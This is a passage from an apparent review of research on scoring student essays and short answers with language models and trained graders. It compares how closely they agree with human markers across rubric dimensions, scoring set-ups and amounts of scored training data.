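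Kay and colleagues showed that the same model can be either harsh or lenient with the same rubric. GPT-5.1 Instant scored essays an average of 3.6 marks below the human average when given one at a time, but 7.3 marks above it when it marked all 50 in a single conversation. The difference of about 11 marks is larger than a degree class. Kay and colleagues could not explain it, though they speculate that the model's standard drifted upwards as it went through the essays. A teacher who pastes a whole class's work into one chat could therefore get quite different marks from one who opens a new chat for each student.

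### When human marks are a poor guide

Agreement with human markers can be close to zero. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025), five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, scored 67 project proposals by Italian master's students in psychology. Their QWK with the human scores ranged from −0.04 to 0.02.

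However, the human scores gave the models little variation to match, with an average of 26.3 out of 30 and a standard deviation of about 2 points. Two people had rated the essays, but nobody recorded who scored which, so Gaggioli and colleagues could not calculate human-human agreement. The models' scores varied even less, and three of the five models gave every essay full marks for relevance. The study shows that these models could not reproduce the small differences the lecturers saw, but not whether another lecturer could have.

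In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) measured agreement among five experienced markers at Durham University, who each marked 60 scripts of five short physics essays. The rank correlation between two markers averaged 0.054, so one marker's ranking barely predicted another's. The paper's reliability figures imply that an ideal grader would correlate at only about 0.39 with the average of the five human marks. The models' rank correlation with that average was near zero, but they were tested on only 55 scripts, so this is weak evidence that they judge essays any worse than people do.

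The same models did much better on short physics questions with definite answers. On 1,151 questions from school exams and textbooks, their rank correlations with the human marks were 0.72 to 0.85 without a model solution and 0.82 to 0.89 with one. Older GPT models, not students, wrote all the answers, so Yeadon and colleagues treat these results as an upper bound. They also gave the models deliberately wrong solutions, for example with the sign reversed or the number doubled. Marking errors rose sharply, partly because the models gave almost no marks to some correct answers that differed from the false solution.

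### Newer models

Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, tested 22 models, some released months after those in Corsi and colleagues' study. The essays came from ASAP 2.0, a newer set of argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, scored from 1 to 6. Each model received the official rubric and one essay at a time. Eighteen of the models were open-weight, so a school can run them on its own computers and keep students' work private.

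None of the 18 models reached a QWK of 0.70 on 1,000 essays. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 0.604 and the median was 0.481, while human raters agree with each other at 0.745 on this dataset. Bigger and newer models were not reliably better. Gemma-4-31B, with 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), scored 0.578, which is not statistically different from the score of GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion. GLM-5.3 scored about 0.10 lower than GLM-5.2.

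All 18 models spread their scores less widely than the human raters did. Human raters gave 85% of the essays a 2, 3 or 4, and the models gave those scores 97% of the time. Essays with a human score of 6 got an average of 4.0 from the models. On average, twelve models were harsher than the human raters, and the rest were about level or more lenient. Kimi-K2.6's scores were also compressed, even though their average was almost exactly the same as the human average.

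Anthropic's models did better, with a QWK of 0.748 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.734 for Claude Opus 5.5, about the same as the agreement between human raters. Rangel and Davalos ran them on only the first 50 essays, and the interval for Fable 5.1 is 0.59 to 0.85. Those 50 essays may also have been easier to score than the rest, since the open-weight model MiniMax-M2.7 had 0.61 on them and 0.50 on the full thousand. The essays are public, so Rangel and Davalos can't rule out that some models saw them in training. Still, these are the best results here for a model working from a rubric alone, and they suggest that the newest models could be close to the 0.70 threshold on short school essays. The results may not carry over to university work, because half of the ASAP 2.0 essays are under about 345 words, while Corsi and colleagues' assignments averaged 1,300 to 1,700 words and came from 87 different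 tasks.

### Adding scored examples

The simplest way to use scored work is to put it in the prompt. Yeadon and colleagues gave their models five marked scripts, chosen to range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the human marks. Without these scripts, the models averaged 52 to 54 marks, while human markers averaged 66. With them, the models' average rose to 64, and each model's average error, previously 10 to 25 marks, fell to between 3 and 6.

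The rank correlation stayed near zero despite this apparently large improvement. The examples had taught the models which marks are common, but not how to tell better essays from worse ones. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that giving every script a mark of 66 would have produced an average error of about 2.3 marks, smaller than any model's. Kay and colleagues also tried showing the models human marks, with and without the markers' comments, and found modest and inconsistent gains.

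Rangel and Davalos left the prompt alone and used scored essays to correct the scores afterwards. They averaged the scores of the three best open-weight models, combined the result with the essay's length, and learned from a sample of human scores where each score level begins. In one run with 100 scored essays, the formula was

s = −6.91 + 0.57 × (average model score) + 1.39 × ln(number of words)

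and an essay needed an s of more than 3.43 to earn a 4 and more than 4.08 to earn a 5. If all three models gave a 610-word essay a 3, its s would be about 3.7, so its final score would be 4. The human score for this essay was 5, so the correction removed half of the error.

With 25 scored essays, this method had a QWK of 0.716 on the remaining essays, and with 100 it had 0.758. When Rangel and Davalos fitted the formula to six questions and applied it to the seventh as a new question, the QWK averaged 0.74 and was at least 0.70 on five of the seven. Applying new boundaries to a single model's scores did not help, because there are few places to set boundaries when a model gives almost every essay a 2, 3 or 4.

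This formula relies heavily on essay length. Length alone, with score boundaries set from 100 scored essays, had a QWK of 0.688, higher than any open-weight model working from the rubric. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length for decisions that matter to students, since it can reward padding. They recommend it as a baseline, because if a language model can't beat a word count, its agreement with human raters means little.

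### Trained graders against zero-shot marking

When researchers have enough scored essays to train a grader, it still agrees with human raters more closely than a zero-shot model does. On ASAP 2.0, Rangel and Davalos cite trained graders with QWKs of 0.78 to 0.80, compared with 0.604 for the best open-weight model working from the rubric. Some of that advantage may come from copying the raters' biases.

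*When Rubrics Change* (2026), a study of scoring essays for critical thinking, tested one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with and without training on scored essays, which separates the effect of training from differences between models. Training raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.251 to 0.346 and exact agreement from 37% to 40%, but the model was still far from reliable. The best trained version performed about as well as GPT-5-mini, a much newer commercial model, did from a prompt.

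Training a model to grade now takes fewer scored essays than it used to, at least for some tasks. Rangel and Davalos cite a 2026 study by Gayed in which the open-weight model Gemma-3-27B, after light training on 480 essays, reached a QWK of 0.70 on English-learner essays. Many earlier graders were trained on thousands of essays, but 480 is still more than most teachers mark for a single assignment.

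## Which parts of a rubric are scored least reliably?

The results for language models so far are mostly for one overall score or mark per text. Agreement on single dimensions is usually lower, and Li and colleagues found that it can vary greatly within one study. Recent studies only partly support the expectation that agreement is best on grammar and spelling, where a grader can point to each error, and worst on argument and coherence. Grammar is the main exception to this pattern.

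### Whole essays and single dimensions

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, all open-weight models, on three public sets of essays. They gave the models no scored examples. ASAP 2.0 has 24,728 essays, each with one holistic score. ELLIPSE has 6,482 essays, scored from 1 to 5 in half points on six dimensions. DREsS has 8,487 essays by people learning English as a foreign language, scored on three dimensions.

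The 70-billion-parameter Llama model agreed best with the human scores on all three sets, ahead of the 405-billion version. Its QWK was 0.60 on the holistic scores of ASAP 2.0, but averaged 0.41 over the dimensions of DREsS and 0.32 over those of ELLIPSE. Some of that drop probably comes from the human scores, since raters also agree with each other much less on ELLIPSE than on ASAP 2.0.

The table gives this model's results when the prompt listed only the names of the dimensions and the scale. The last column uses Uto's formula for QWK to estimate what agreement would have been if the model's average score had matched the human average.

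| Set | Dimension | QWK | Average model score minus human score | Estimated QWK without that gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE | Cohesion | 0.57 | −0.12 | 0.58 |
| ELLIPSE | Syntax | 0.41 | −0.48 | 0.54 |
| ELLIPSE | Vocabulary | 0.28 | −0.55 | 0.43 |
| ELLIPSE | Phraseology | 0.25 | −0.74 | 0.45 |
| ELLIPSE | Conventions | 0.22 | −1.05 | 0.52 |
| ELLIPSE | Grammar | 0.20 | −1.04 | 0.49 |
| DREsS | Language | 0.46 | −0.50 | 0.56 |
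| DREsS | Organization | 0.39 | −0.24 | 0.41 |
| DREsS | Content | 0.39 | +0.18 | 0.40 |

On grammar, the model gave the same score as the human reference on only 7% of essays. Its scores were a full point too low on average, which accounts for most of the low QWK. Without that bias, the ELLIPSE dimensions would run from about 0.43 to 0.58 instead of 0.20 to 0.57, and grammar and conventions would rank in the middle. These estimates are rough, because the published figures are averages over two parts of each set and a grader that works in half points can't shift its scores by exactly 1.04 points. Still, the model seems to tell weak grammar from strong about as well as it judges most other dimensions, but to score it more harshly than the human reference does.

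For content and organization in DREsS, the model's average score is close to the human average, but the model often ranks essays differently than human raters do. Adding a constant to its scores would therefore barely improve agreement.

Kucia and colleagues suggest that the models concentrate on formal correctness, while human raters are more lenient if the message is clear. They also note that their prompt did not say who the writers were, so the models may have judged them by native-speaker standards. In *Automated scoring in the era of artificial intelligence*, Aydın, Kışla and colleagues (2025) similarly found that GPT-4o, scoring 590 essays by adults learning Turkish, over-penalised mistakes in word forms and vocabulary that are common among learners. This matters for any test that scores conventions separately, as the Texas state test does.

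### Estimating the bias

Kucia and colleagues estimated how many essays a user would need to notice that a model is too harsh or too lenient on average. They started with five essays, drew 10,000 bootstrap samples from them and checked whether the 95% interval for the bias excluded zero. If it did not, they added five more essays and repeated the process.

On ELLIPSE, five essays were enough to detect bias in at least half of the combinations of model, dimension and prompt, and none needed more than 85. On ASAP 2.0, the best model with the full rubric had a bias of only −0.05, so detecting it took 515 essays in one part of the set and 1,460 in the other. For content scores in DREsS, 6,508 essays in one part of the set were too few to detect any bias.

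Detecting a bias takes far fewer essays than measuring it. From the published figures, the gap between the model's grammar score and the human score has a standard deviation of about 0.63 points. Five essays would therefore give the average gap to within about 0.55 points, and 50 essays to within about 0.17. A school would need the larger sample to correct the grammar scores, which fits the 30 to 100 essays that Sunkavalli recommends. Rechecking the interval after every five essays raises the chance of finding a bias that doesn't exist.

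### Short prompts and full rubrics

Kucia and colleagues compared the short prompt with one that described every score level. On the holistic scores, the full descriptions improved agreement for all five models, from 0.53 to 0.60 for the best model. On DREsS, the full descriptions lowered agreement for all five models, by 0.02 to 0.05. Kucia and colleagues conclude that short prompts generally work better for separate dimensions, but on ELLIPSE only two models did better with the short prompt, while two did better with the full rubric and one did equally well with both.

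They suggest that long descriptions of several dimensions interfere with one another. The best model's results on ELLIPSE also fit a simpler explanation, that the full rubric made the model stricter without changing how well it ordered the essays. With the full rubric, its cohesion scores went from 0.12 points too low to 0.55 too low, but the correlation implied by Uto's formula barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.59. Averaged over the six dimensions, the implied correlation was 0.51 with the short prompt and 0.50 with the full one. The choice of prompt may therefore not matter much to a school that corrects for bias.

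### A rubric of yes-or-no points

Kafle and colleagues studied a cybersecurity exercise whose rubric looks much better suited to a machine, because nearly every point depended on whether certain information was there. Each of the 35 teams wrote a summary for managers and an advisory, with screenshots, for everyone at the university. An image model described the screenshots in words, and a text model then scored the advisory. The table shows how often the models' scores equalled the instructors'. The range covers four small models on three computers, and the large model is GPT-OSS 120B.

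| Document | What the rubric asks for | Small models | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | The phishing site was disabled | 86–97% | 89% |
| Summary | Users were contacted and their passwords reset | 74–89% | 57% |
| Summary | A security advisory was issued | 66–86% | 83% |
| Summary | Both incident reports are mentioned | 69–71% | 46% |
| Advisory | The sender's address | 74–94% | 83% |
| Advisory | A screenshot of the phishing email | 54–89% | 37% |
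| Advisory | A screenshot of the phishing website | 69–83% | 77% |
| Advisory | All sections, with meaningful content | 29–54% | 40% |

The study's main figure of 97% agreement is the highest single result for the summaries, and the abstract's 94% for reports with images is the highest single result for the advisories. Averaged over the four criteria, the small models matched the instructors on 76% to 83% of the summary scores and 61% to 76% of the advisory scores. The large model matched them on 69% of the summary scores and 59% of the advisory scores.

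The criterion with the lowest agreement covers six sections: title, date, audience, summary, recommendations and references. A team earns 2 points if all are good, 1 if one is missing or weak, and 0 otherwise. A grader that judged each section correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all six right only 53% of the time. This criterion also has three possible scores while the others have two, so random guessing would match the instructors on a third of the teams instead of half. With 35 teams, gaps of 10 or 15 points between criteria could easily be noise, but the gap between 97% and 54% is too large to be explained that way.

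### Answers, knowledge and skills

The German benchmark *ALICE* (Sun, Gombert and colleagues, 2026) contains 16,572 answers to 112 school questions in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics. Each answer has a three-level score for overall correctness. Except in mathematics, experts also scored how well the answer used particular concepts, on up to four levels, and whether it showed particular scientific skills, usually on two.

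One physics question asks students for two "the more… the more" conclusions about how to position a solar cell. A student who writes one about the angle of the light and one about shading gets full marks for correctness. To reach the top level for the concept of energy conversion, the student must also indicate that radiation becomes electrical energy. Correctness therefore correlates with the knowledge scores (0.79) and the skill scores (0.63) but doesn't determine them.

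Sun and colleagues trained networks to compare an answer with each level description and choose the best match. They also trained ordinary classifiers, and gave general language models the rubric without scored examples. They tested the trained graders on new answers to questions used in training and on 22 questions left out of training. The table gives the best QWK in each setting.

| Score | Two human raters, by subject | Trained grader, familiar questions | Trained grader, new questions | Zero-shot model, new questions |
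|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | – | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Knowledge | 0.72–0.86 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Skills | 0.65–0.78 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.37 |

On familiar questions, the trained graders agreed with the human scores about as closely as human raters agreed with each other. Their agreement fell on new questions, most of all on knowledge, where the best zero-shot model, GPT-5-mini, did better than any trained grader. Skills had the lowest QWK throughout, but knowledge had the lowest macro-F1 on new questions (0.60, against 0.65 for skills and 0.70 for correctness). Macro-F1 averages performance over the score levels and gives no credit for near misses. Giving GPT-5-mini the level descriptions rather than only the level names raised its QWK from 0.32 to 0.67 on correctness, but only from 0.22 to 0.24 on skills.

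### Scoring dimensions separately or together

A developer can ask a language model to score all the dimensions in one reply or send a separate request for each. Separate requests might be expected to work better, because *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) lists the number of components a rater must consider at once, and how much they interact, among the things that make a rating task demanding.

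*Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026) found that models came closer to human scores when they scored all the criteria in a single request than when they scored each one separately. The study had seven models score 55 research proposals by computer science undergraduates on 31 criteria. The single request also costs less. The full list may help a model distinguish what each criterion covers from what the others cover, but that is a guess.

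The evidence is limited because the measure compares the mix of scores that people and models gave to groups of proposals, which is less strict than comparing scores proposal by proposal. The human scores were also very noisy, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.20 between two instructors.

Scoring every dimension at once could let a general impression of the text influence each score, which psychologists call the halo effect. Some results from the Turkish study look like this. GPT-4o's total scores correlated at 0.73 with the human totals, and its scores on single dimensions correlated at between 0.44 (format) and 0.65 (task completion). On four of the six dimensions, one of the model's other scores predicted the human score better than its score for that dimension did. For example, the human vocabulary scores correlated at 0.52 with the model's vocabulary scores and at 0.58 with its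 task completion scores.

*Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of second-language assessment, used separate prompts to compare GPT-4.1's scores with human scores for complexity. The correlation was 0.927 when the prompt asked only for an overall score and 0.848 when it asked for a complexity score. A correlation above 0.9 with human scores for one dimension may therefore be weak evidence that the model assessed that dimension.

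These patterns don't prove that models have a stronger halo effect than people, because good writers tend to be good at several things. The human scores for task completion and coherence in the Turkish study also correlated at 0.82. Sunkavalli measured how closely a rater's errors on different dimensions of the same essay go together, after adjusting for essay quality and rater harshness. On one ASAP prompt, the models' median was 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On another, it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. No model had a stronger halo effect than the more affected human rater.

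### Why some dimensions are harder

Kafle and colleagues argue that models are most reliable when a point depends on evidence that is easy to identify, and least reliable when it depends on context or on the whole document. The site-disabled and sections criteria fit this pattern, as does a result in *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for scoring with language models. Gemini 3 Flash scored students' chemistry answers after seeing five examples, and agreement was best on a question that asked students to find the errors in a flawed answer, with kappa above 0.76 on six of its seven criteria.

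In one case from *Exposía*, instructors and models disagreed on a score when the evidence was spread out. The draft described its aims in broad terms and never stated a research question. The two instructors gave it 1 and 0 out of 2. GPT-5.2 gave it 0 because there was no explicit question, Claude Opus 4.6 gave it 1, and Llama 3.3 gave it 2 and described the question as clearly formulated.

Rubric items with evidence that a reader can point to aren't always scored reliably. The format of a Turkish email is easy to see, yet it had the lowest correlation of the six dimensions. In ELLIPSE, cohesion had the highest QWK, although it involves the whole essay. In the American lab reports, VerAs missed most of the students who had earned credit for one equation. Two of the small models in the Czech study matched the instructors on only about two-thirds of teams when judging whether the team had mentioned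 issuing an advisory.

Kafle and colleagues also blame all-or-nothing points, because a partly correct answer gets 0 and a small difference in reading becomes a full disagreement. That could explain the criterion on incident reports, which gives a single point for mentioning two reports. It can't explain why agreement was lowest on the sections criterion, the only one with partial credit. In the chemistry answers, too, a partial-credit criterion lowered the agreement on its question. An intermediate score replaces one difficult boundary with two, and Sun and colleagues found that the intermediate levels were the hardest for their graders.

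Vague descriptions make those boundaries harder to locate. The Czech rubric does not say when content is "meaningful". Sun and colleagues found that neighbouring levels in *ALICE* usually overlap. If the higher level requires two things and the lower one requires either, an answer with both satisfies both descriptions. Clearer wording might not be enough to fix this. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), rewriting unclear parts of rubrics without adding requirements made language models agree more with one another, but changed their agreement with people by less than 0.01. The texts were summaries, dialogues and medical answers, so the result may not carry over to student essays. It does suggest that a model can consistently interpret a phrase differently from the raters.

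Disagreement among human raters explains more of the difference in reliability between criteria than any of these factors, at least for models that are not systematically harsh. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), a study of physics exam answers, the intraclass correlation among human raters was 0.93 for physics knowledge, 0.89 for mathematical skill and 0.77 for one of the problem-solving criteria. Adding GPT-4o to the group lowered these figures to 0.91 to 0.92, 0.82 to 0.85 and 0.68 to 0.71, respectively. The human raters in *ALICE* also agreed less on skills than on knowledge in all three subjects. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers of Korean essays agreed only weakly on creativity and natural phrasing, so an automated grader has no stable human score to match on those criteria.

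Low scores on chance-corrected measures such as kappa and alpha can also result from the kappa paradox, in which these measures are low even though raters mostly agree, because nearly all the answers get the same score. In the chemistry study, 93% of the answers met one criterion, and kappa on it was about 0 despite high accuracy. The instructors in *Exposía* had the same problem with the proposals' metadata, where their raw agreement was 0.83 but their alpha was 0.00. Their raw agreement was lowest on methodology, at 0.62, compared with 0.93 on the schedule.

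Human disagreement does not explain why the models score grammar a full point too low, since noise in the human scores would not shift the average in one direction. Nor does it explain the zero-shot QWK of 0.37 for skills, when human raters reached 0.65 to 0.78. Kucia and colleagues had only one reference score per essay, so they could not separate the models' errors from reasonable differences of opinion about content and organization.

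*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison by criterion, covering 15 open-weight models, 631 German answers and 103 criteria. The human raters reached acceptable agreement on 32 of the 72 criteria in medicine, which mostly ask whether an answer names a particular diagnosis, test or treatment. They reached it on only 5 of the 31 in economics, where they also had to count arguments and judge coherence. The raters also differed, with doctoral students scoring the medical answers and student assistants scoring the economics ones.

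Replacing one rater with the best combination of model and prompt maintained or raised agreement on 91 of the 103 criteria. This test is easier to pass than it sounds because Baumartz and colleagues chose from about 50 combinations for each task, so the best one probably did well partly by luck. Also, where the raters barely agree with one another, replacing one of them can't lower agreement much.

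## What happens when labelled examples are missing?

Even when human raters are consistent, a trained grader needs enough of their scores to learn from. Researchers call a human judgement attached to a text a label, and labels are often missing because reading student work is slow. A developer may have scores for a set of reports but no record of which sentences earned them, or hundreds of essays that nobody has scored. A new assignment starts with no scored work, and some rubric dimensions exist for one assignment but not for another.

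### Scores without marked sentences

Nobody had marked the relevant sentences in the college physics reports, so VerAs learned to select them using whether each rubric dimension's score was above 0 as the training signal.

Atil and colleagues tested how much this helped by removing or replacing one part of the system at a time. The table gives agreement with the human scores, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

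| Version | Pendulum dimensions | Newton dimensions | Total scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full VerAs | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Three random sentences instead of the verifier's | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| No verifier, report cut to fit | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Three chosen sentences but no full report | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Loss that ignores the order of the scores | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

Three random sentences worked no better than using no verifier. The three chosen sentences, without the rest of the report, did nearly as well on the dimensions as the full system, so they must contain much of the information needed for grading. This is good evidence that a network can learn roughly which sentences matter from scores alone.

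The verifier chooses sentences and also decides whether a report deserves any credit on a dimension. The version with random sentences probably lost that decision too, which may explain some of the drop in agreement from 0.46 to 0.27. The drop therefore doesn't show that the verifier chose the right sentences. The loss function matters about as much as the verifier, since replacing it lowered agreement on the dimensions by nearly the same amount.

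FiD-KD, the question-answering system in the same study, instead trains its sentence finder with the weights its scorer gives to sentences as the training labels. It worked best when it passed 25 sentences to the scorer, about as many as an average report contains, so it was hardly selecting anything.

A language model can also mark the sentences, as Atil and colleagues suggest for future work. The testing company Pearson has done something similar for Navvy, a tool that highlights run-on sentences, fragments and comma errors in schoolchildren's writing. *Distilling LLM Error Judgments into Small, Calibrated Models for K–12 Writing Feedback*, an announcement of a talk on 9 December 2026 at the US National Council on Measurement in Education, describes the method. Pearson had no essays with errors marked by people, so it had a language model mark the errors in 4,880 essays from grades 3 to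 8. A person checked a sample of these markings, and Pearson trained a small network on the rest.

Pearson then measured how well the small network agreed with the language model on essays kept out of training. A network that agreed perfectly would repeat all of the language model's mistakes, so the check by a human annotator is more important. The announcement gives no results for either check.

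### Labels from a tool instead of a person

Atil and colleagues used roughly 2,000 middle-school essays on roller coasters, but only 159 had reliable human labels. PyrEval labelled the rest. It agreed with the human labels on 76% of judgements for the first essay assignment and 80% for the second.

PyrEval needs only four or five good example texts to start. Gao, Sun and Passonneau (2019), in *Automated Pyramid Summarization Evaluation*, built it to score summaries, and it works like this:

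1. It splits the sentences of the reference texts into clauses and converts each clause into an embedding.
2. It groups clauses from different reference texts that have similar meanings. Each group is a content unit.
3. It weights each unit by the number of reference texts that express it. An idea in all five gets a weight of 5, and an idea in only one gets a weight of 1.
4. It splits the student's text in the same way and matches its clauses to the units, choosing the set of matches with the highest total weight. Each unit counts only once, so a student gains nothing by repeating an idea.

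*Automated Support to Scaffold Students’ Written Explanations in Science*, by Singh, Passonneau and colleagues, describes a version for science essays. One of its units combines four ways of defining kinetic energy, including that a moving object has kinetic energy and that kinetic energy is the energy of an object due to its motion. A student who writes something close in meaning to either gets credit for the idea.

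Setting up PyrEval for the roller-coaster essays still took some human labelling. In *How Well Can You Articulate that Idea?*, Sheikhi Karizaki, Gnesdilow and colleagues built 21 content models from seven good student essays. They kept the model that did best on 39 labelled essays, then edited its five reference essays by hand. Accuracy was 79.5% on those 39 essays and 74.4% on 120 later essays from classrooms. The drop is unsurprising, because they had chosen the model for its results on the first set.

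On the classroom essays, PyrEval found 90.5% of the ideas that students had expressed, but only 75.5% of the ideas it credited were really there. Those figures imply roughly the following counts for the 720 judgements (120 essays with six ideas each):

| | PyrEval: idea present | PyrEval: idea missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: idea present | 429 | 45 | 474 |
| Human: idea missing | 139 | 107 | 246 |

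When a student had left an idea out, PyrEval credited it more than half the time. PyrEval was right on 74% of judgements, not far above the 66% that a program would get by crediting every idea in every essay.

PyrEval also made systematic errors. It chooses the matches with the highest total weight, which favours finding ideas over rejecting them, and it confuses ideas with similar wording. Sheikhi Karizaki and colleagues counted 1,152 student clauses that were close enough to match both the idea that greater height means more potential energy and the idea that the first drop must be higher than the next hill. Only five clauses matched both the idea about the first drop and the law of conservation of energy.

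The pattern of PyrEval's mistakes matters for a network trained on its labels. If a labeller makes mistakes at random on one essay in five, the network can become more accurate than the labeller. Essays of a certain kind are labelled "present" about 80% of the time, so the network predicts "present" for all of them, and the mistakes cancel out. But if the labeller always credits a certain kind of sentence wrongly, the network learns that mistake too, because nothing in the labels distinguishes it from a rule about good essays.

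The trained networks were no more accurate than PyrEval on either assignment. On the first, the VerAs verifier, FiD-KD and PyrEval all had an accuracy of 0.76. On the second, the VerAs verifier and PyrEval had 0.80 and FiD-KD had 0.78. This is likely because the networks learned PyrEval's systematic errors, though they did not copy it exactly. On the eighth idea in the second assignment, the VerAs verifier had an accuracy of 0.73 and FiD-KD 0.59, compared with 0.78 for PyrEval. Atil and colleagues don't report how often the networks and PyrEval made the same mistake on the same essay, which would test this explanation directly.

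Machine-made labels need not penalise non-standard writing. In *NLP-Enabled Automated Assessment of Scientific Explanations*, Kim, Passonneau and colleagues compared PyrEval with human assessment on essays by 307 eighth-graders and found no such penalty. Sheikhi Karizaki and colleagues found, however, that a vaguely worded clause tends to resemble several ideas at once, which makes a wrong match more likely.

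### A new assignment with no scored work

Researchers call an essay question a prompt, and they use the term cross-prompt scoring when a system scores essays on a question that was not in its training data. Teachers usually face this situation when they set a new assignment. According to *ICLE++* (Li and Ng, 2026), a trained model typically does poorly on a new question unless its developers retrain it on essays answering that question.

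Many published results don't test how well a system scores essays on questions for which it had no labelled examples. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) discusses an earlier study that trained GPT models on 3,192 essays from an English test and reported a QWK of 0.81. The test essays answered the same eight questions as the training essays, so the 0.81 does not measure how well the models would score essays on a new question.

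Researchers usually test cross-prompt grading by training a grader on seven of the eight ASAP questions and testing it on the eighth. Li and Ng think this is strange, because ASAP has two persuasive, two narrative and four source-based questions with different rubrics. A grader tested on one set of stories has learned mostly from essays of other kinds. Their own dataset has 1,006 persuasive essays on ten questions, written by university students learning English. Nearly all are between 500 and 600 words, so a grader can't do well just by rewarding length.

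A trained grader scores answers to new questions better when it is given the rubric. On the German *ALICE* benchmark, where agreement fell on questions left out of training, Sun and colleagues tested a Llama model that assigns each answer to a score level. When the model received only the answer, a sample solution and the name of the concept, its macro-F1 for knowledge on new questions was 0.41. Adding the question and the rubric raised it to 0.53. Comparing the answer with each level description, the method described earlier, raised the best result to 0.60.

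A harder case is a new rubric, which *When Rubrics Change* examined with 500 argumentative essays that people had scored on six critical-thinking rubrics. The researchers kept some rubrics out of training and tested a Llama model on them, with three kinds of preparation:

| Training on the essays to be scored | Macro-F1 on the new rubric |
|---|---|
| None | 0.353 |
| The model's own scores on the other rubrics | 0.376 |
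| Human scores on the other rubrics | 0.431 |

Human scores on other rubrics helped, even though those rubrics measured something different. The model's own scores gave less than a third of that gain, and a gain that small could easily be noise. GPT-5 reached 0.450 without training on scored essays, so for a new rubric a strong language model was at least as good as any of these approaches.

The same study also had a language model rate each essay on six general features, such as how clearly it states its claim and whether it considers other views. No person checked these ratings. Training the Llama model to predict the features along with the score raised the result it got without any preparation from 0.353 to 0.403. The gain disappeared when the model also had to write a short reason for each feature, and the result fell to 0.329.

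Other researchers use a small number of human scores to generate many machine-made scores for training. In *Cyborg Data* (2025), a large language model learns from a small set of hand-scored essays, then scores many more to train another grader. *Adversarial Topic-aware Prompt-tuning for Cross-topic Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) gives each unscored essay on a new topic a provisional score based on the most similar essays. Both methods can pass on systematic errors, as PyrEval's labels did. *Zero-Shot Grammar Competency Estimation Using Large Language Model Generated Pseudo Labels* (2025) notes that some errors in the language model's labels may reduce the final grader's accuracy.

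### How many scored essays are enough?

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques*, measured how agreement grows with the number of scored essays. They trained a BERT-based grader separately on each of the eight ASAP questions. The QWKs below are averages over dimensions and questions. The last column gives results for a stronger version that combines several trained copies of the grader and adds the techniques described below.

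| Essays used for training | Essays used for tuning | Basic grader | With added techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.494 | 0.627 |
| 32 | 32 | 0.599 | 0.675 |
| 128 | 128 | 0.675 | 0.718 |
| about 1,000 | about 350 | 0.720 | 0.744 |

Doubling the number of training essays from 16 to 32 raised the basic grader's QWK by 0.105, while going from 128 to about 1,000 raised it by only 0.045. The techniques helped most when scored essays were scarcest. With 128 training essays, the stronger version did about as well as the basic grader did with 1,000.

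Most of the gain came from adjusting the scores afterwards. A trained grader's scores tend not to reach the ends of the scale, so Choi and colleagues used the tuning essays to measure how far its highest and lowest scores were from the human ones. For example, if scores run from 0 to 1, the grader might score the best tuning essays 0.10 too low and the worst 0.10 too high. If its scores on a new batch then run from 0.22 to 0.88, the method stretches them to run from 0.12 to 0.98, and an essay with 0.77 moves up to 0.84. With 32 tuning essays, the correction relies on only a couple of essays at each end of the scale. It also makes a student's score depend on the best and worst essays in the same batch, which would be hard to defend in an examination.

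Choi and colleagues also had the grader score the remaining unscored essays and learn from its own scores. They ran the grader ten times on each essay with random parts of the network switched off, and kept 256 essays, spread across the scale, whose scores varied least. The grader's QWK was about 0.28 higher on these essays than on the 256 whose scores varied most. But this technique alone raised the grader's QWK on ASAP by only about 0.01 to 0.02. The gain was larger, 0.04 to 0.06, on two sets of essays by English learners.

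Choi and colleagues report that their method reaches 91% of the performance with full data using 32 training essays, but it uses another 32 for tuning, so somebody must score 64 essays for each assignment. They also picked those essays to have a balanced mix of scores, which nobody can do before scoring them. In Li and Ng's dataset, only 19 of 1,006 essays got the highest overall score, so a teacher would have to read about 50 on average to find one.

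With few scored essays, a more elaborate grader can do worse than a simple one. One system that generates its scores as text, one dimension after another, had an average QWK of 0.708 across dimensions with full data but only 0.421 with 32 training essays. The simpler BERT-based grader fell only from 0.701 to 0.593. Choi and colleagues think the text-generating system's early mistakes spread because each score depends on the ones before it.

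Putting scored essays in a language model's prompt doesn't reliably make up for a shortage of labelled examples. In results cited by Choi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B's QWK on ASAP rose from 0.259 with no examples to 0.530 with five and 0.603 with 20, but on ELLIPSE it fell from 0.432 with five to 0.368 with 20. Correcting a language model's scores afterwards, as Rangel and Davalos did with as few as 25 scored essays, looks more promising. Their result is for one overall score, which is easier to match than separate dimensions, but it suggests that a teacher with a few dozen scored essays should try correcting a language model's scores before training a grader.

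### Dimensions that only some assignments have

The version of ASAP that Choi and colleagues used has eleven dimensions, but the essays for each question have scores for only five to seven of them. The persuasive essays have scores for organization but not narrativity, and the source-based essays have scores for narrativity but not organization. A developer training one grader on all the essays has to decide how to handle the missing scores.

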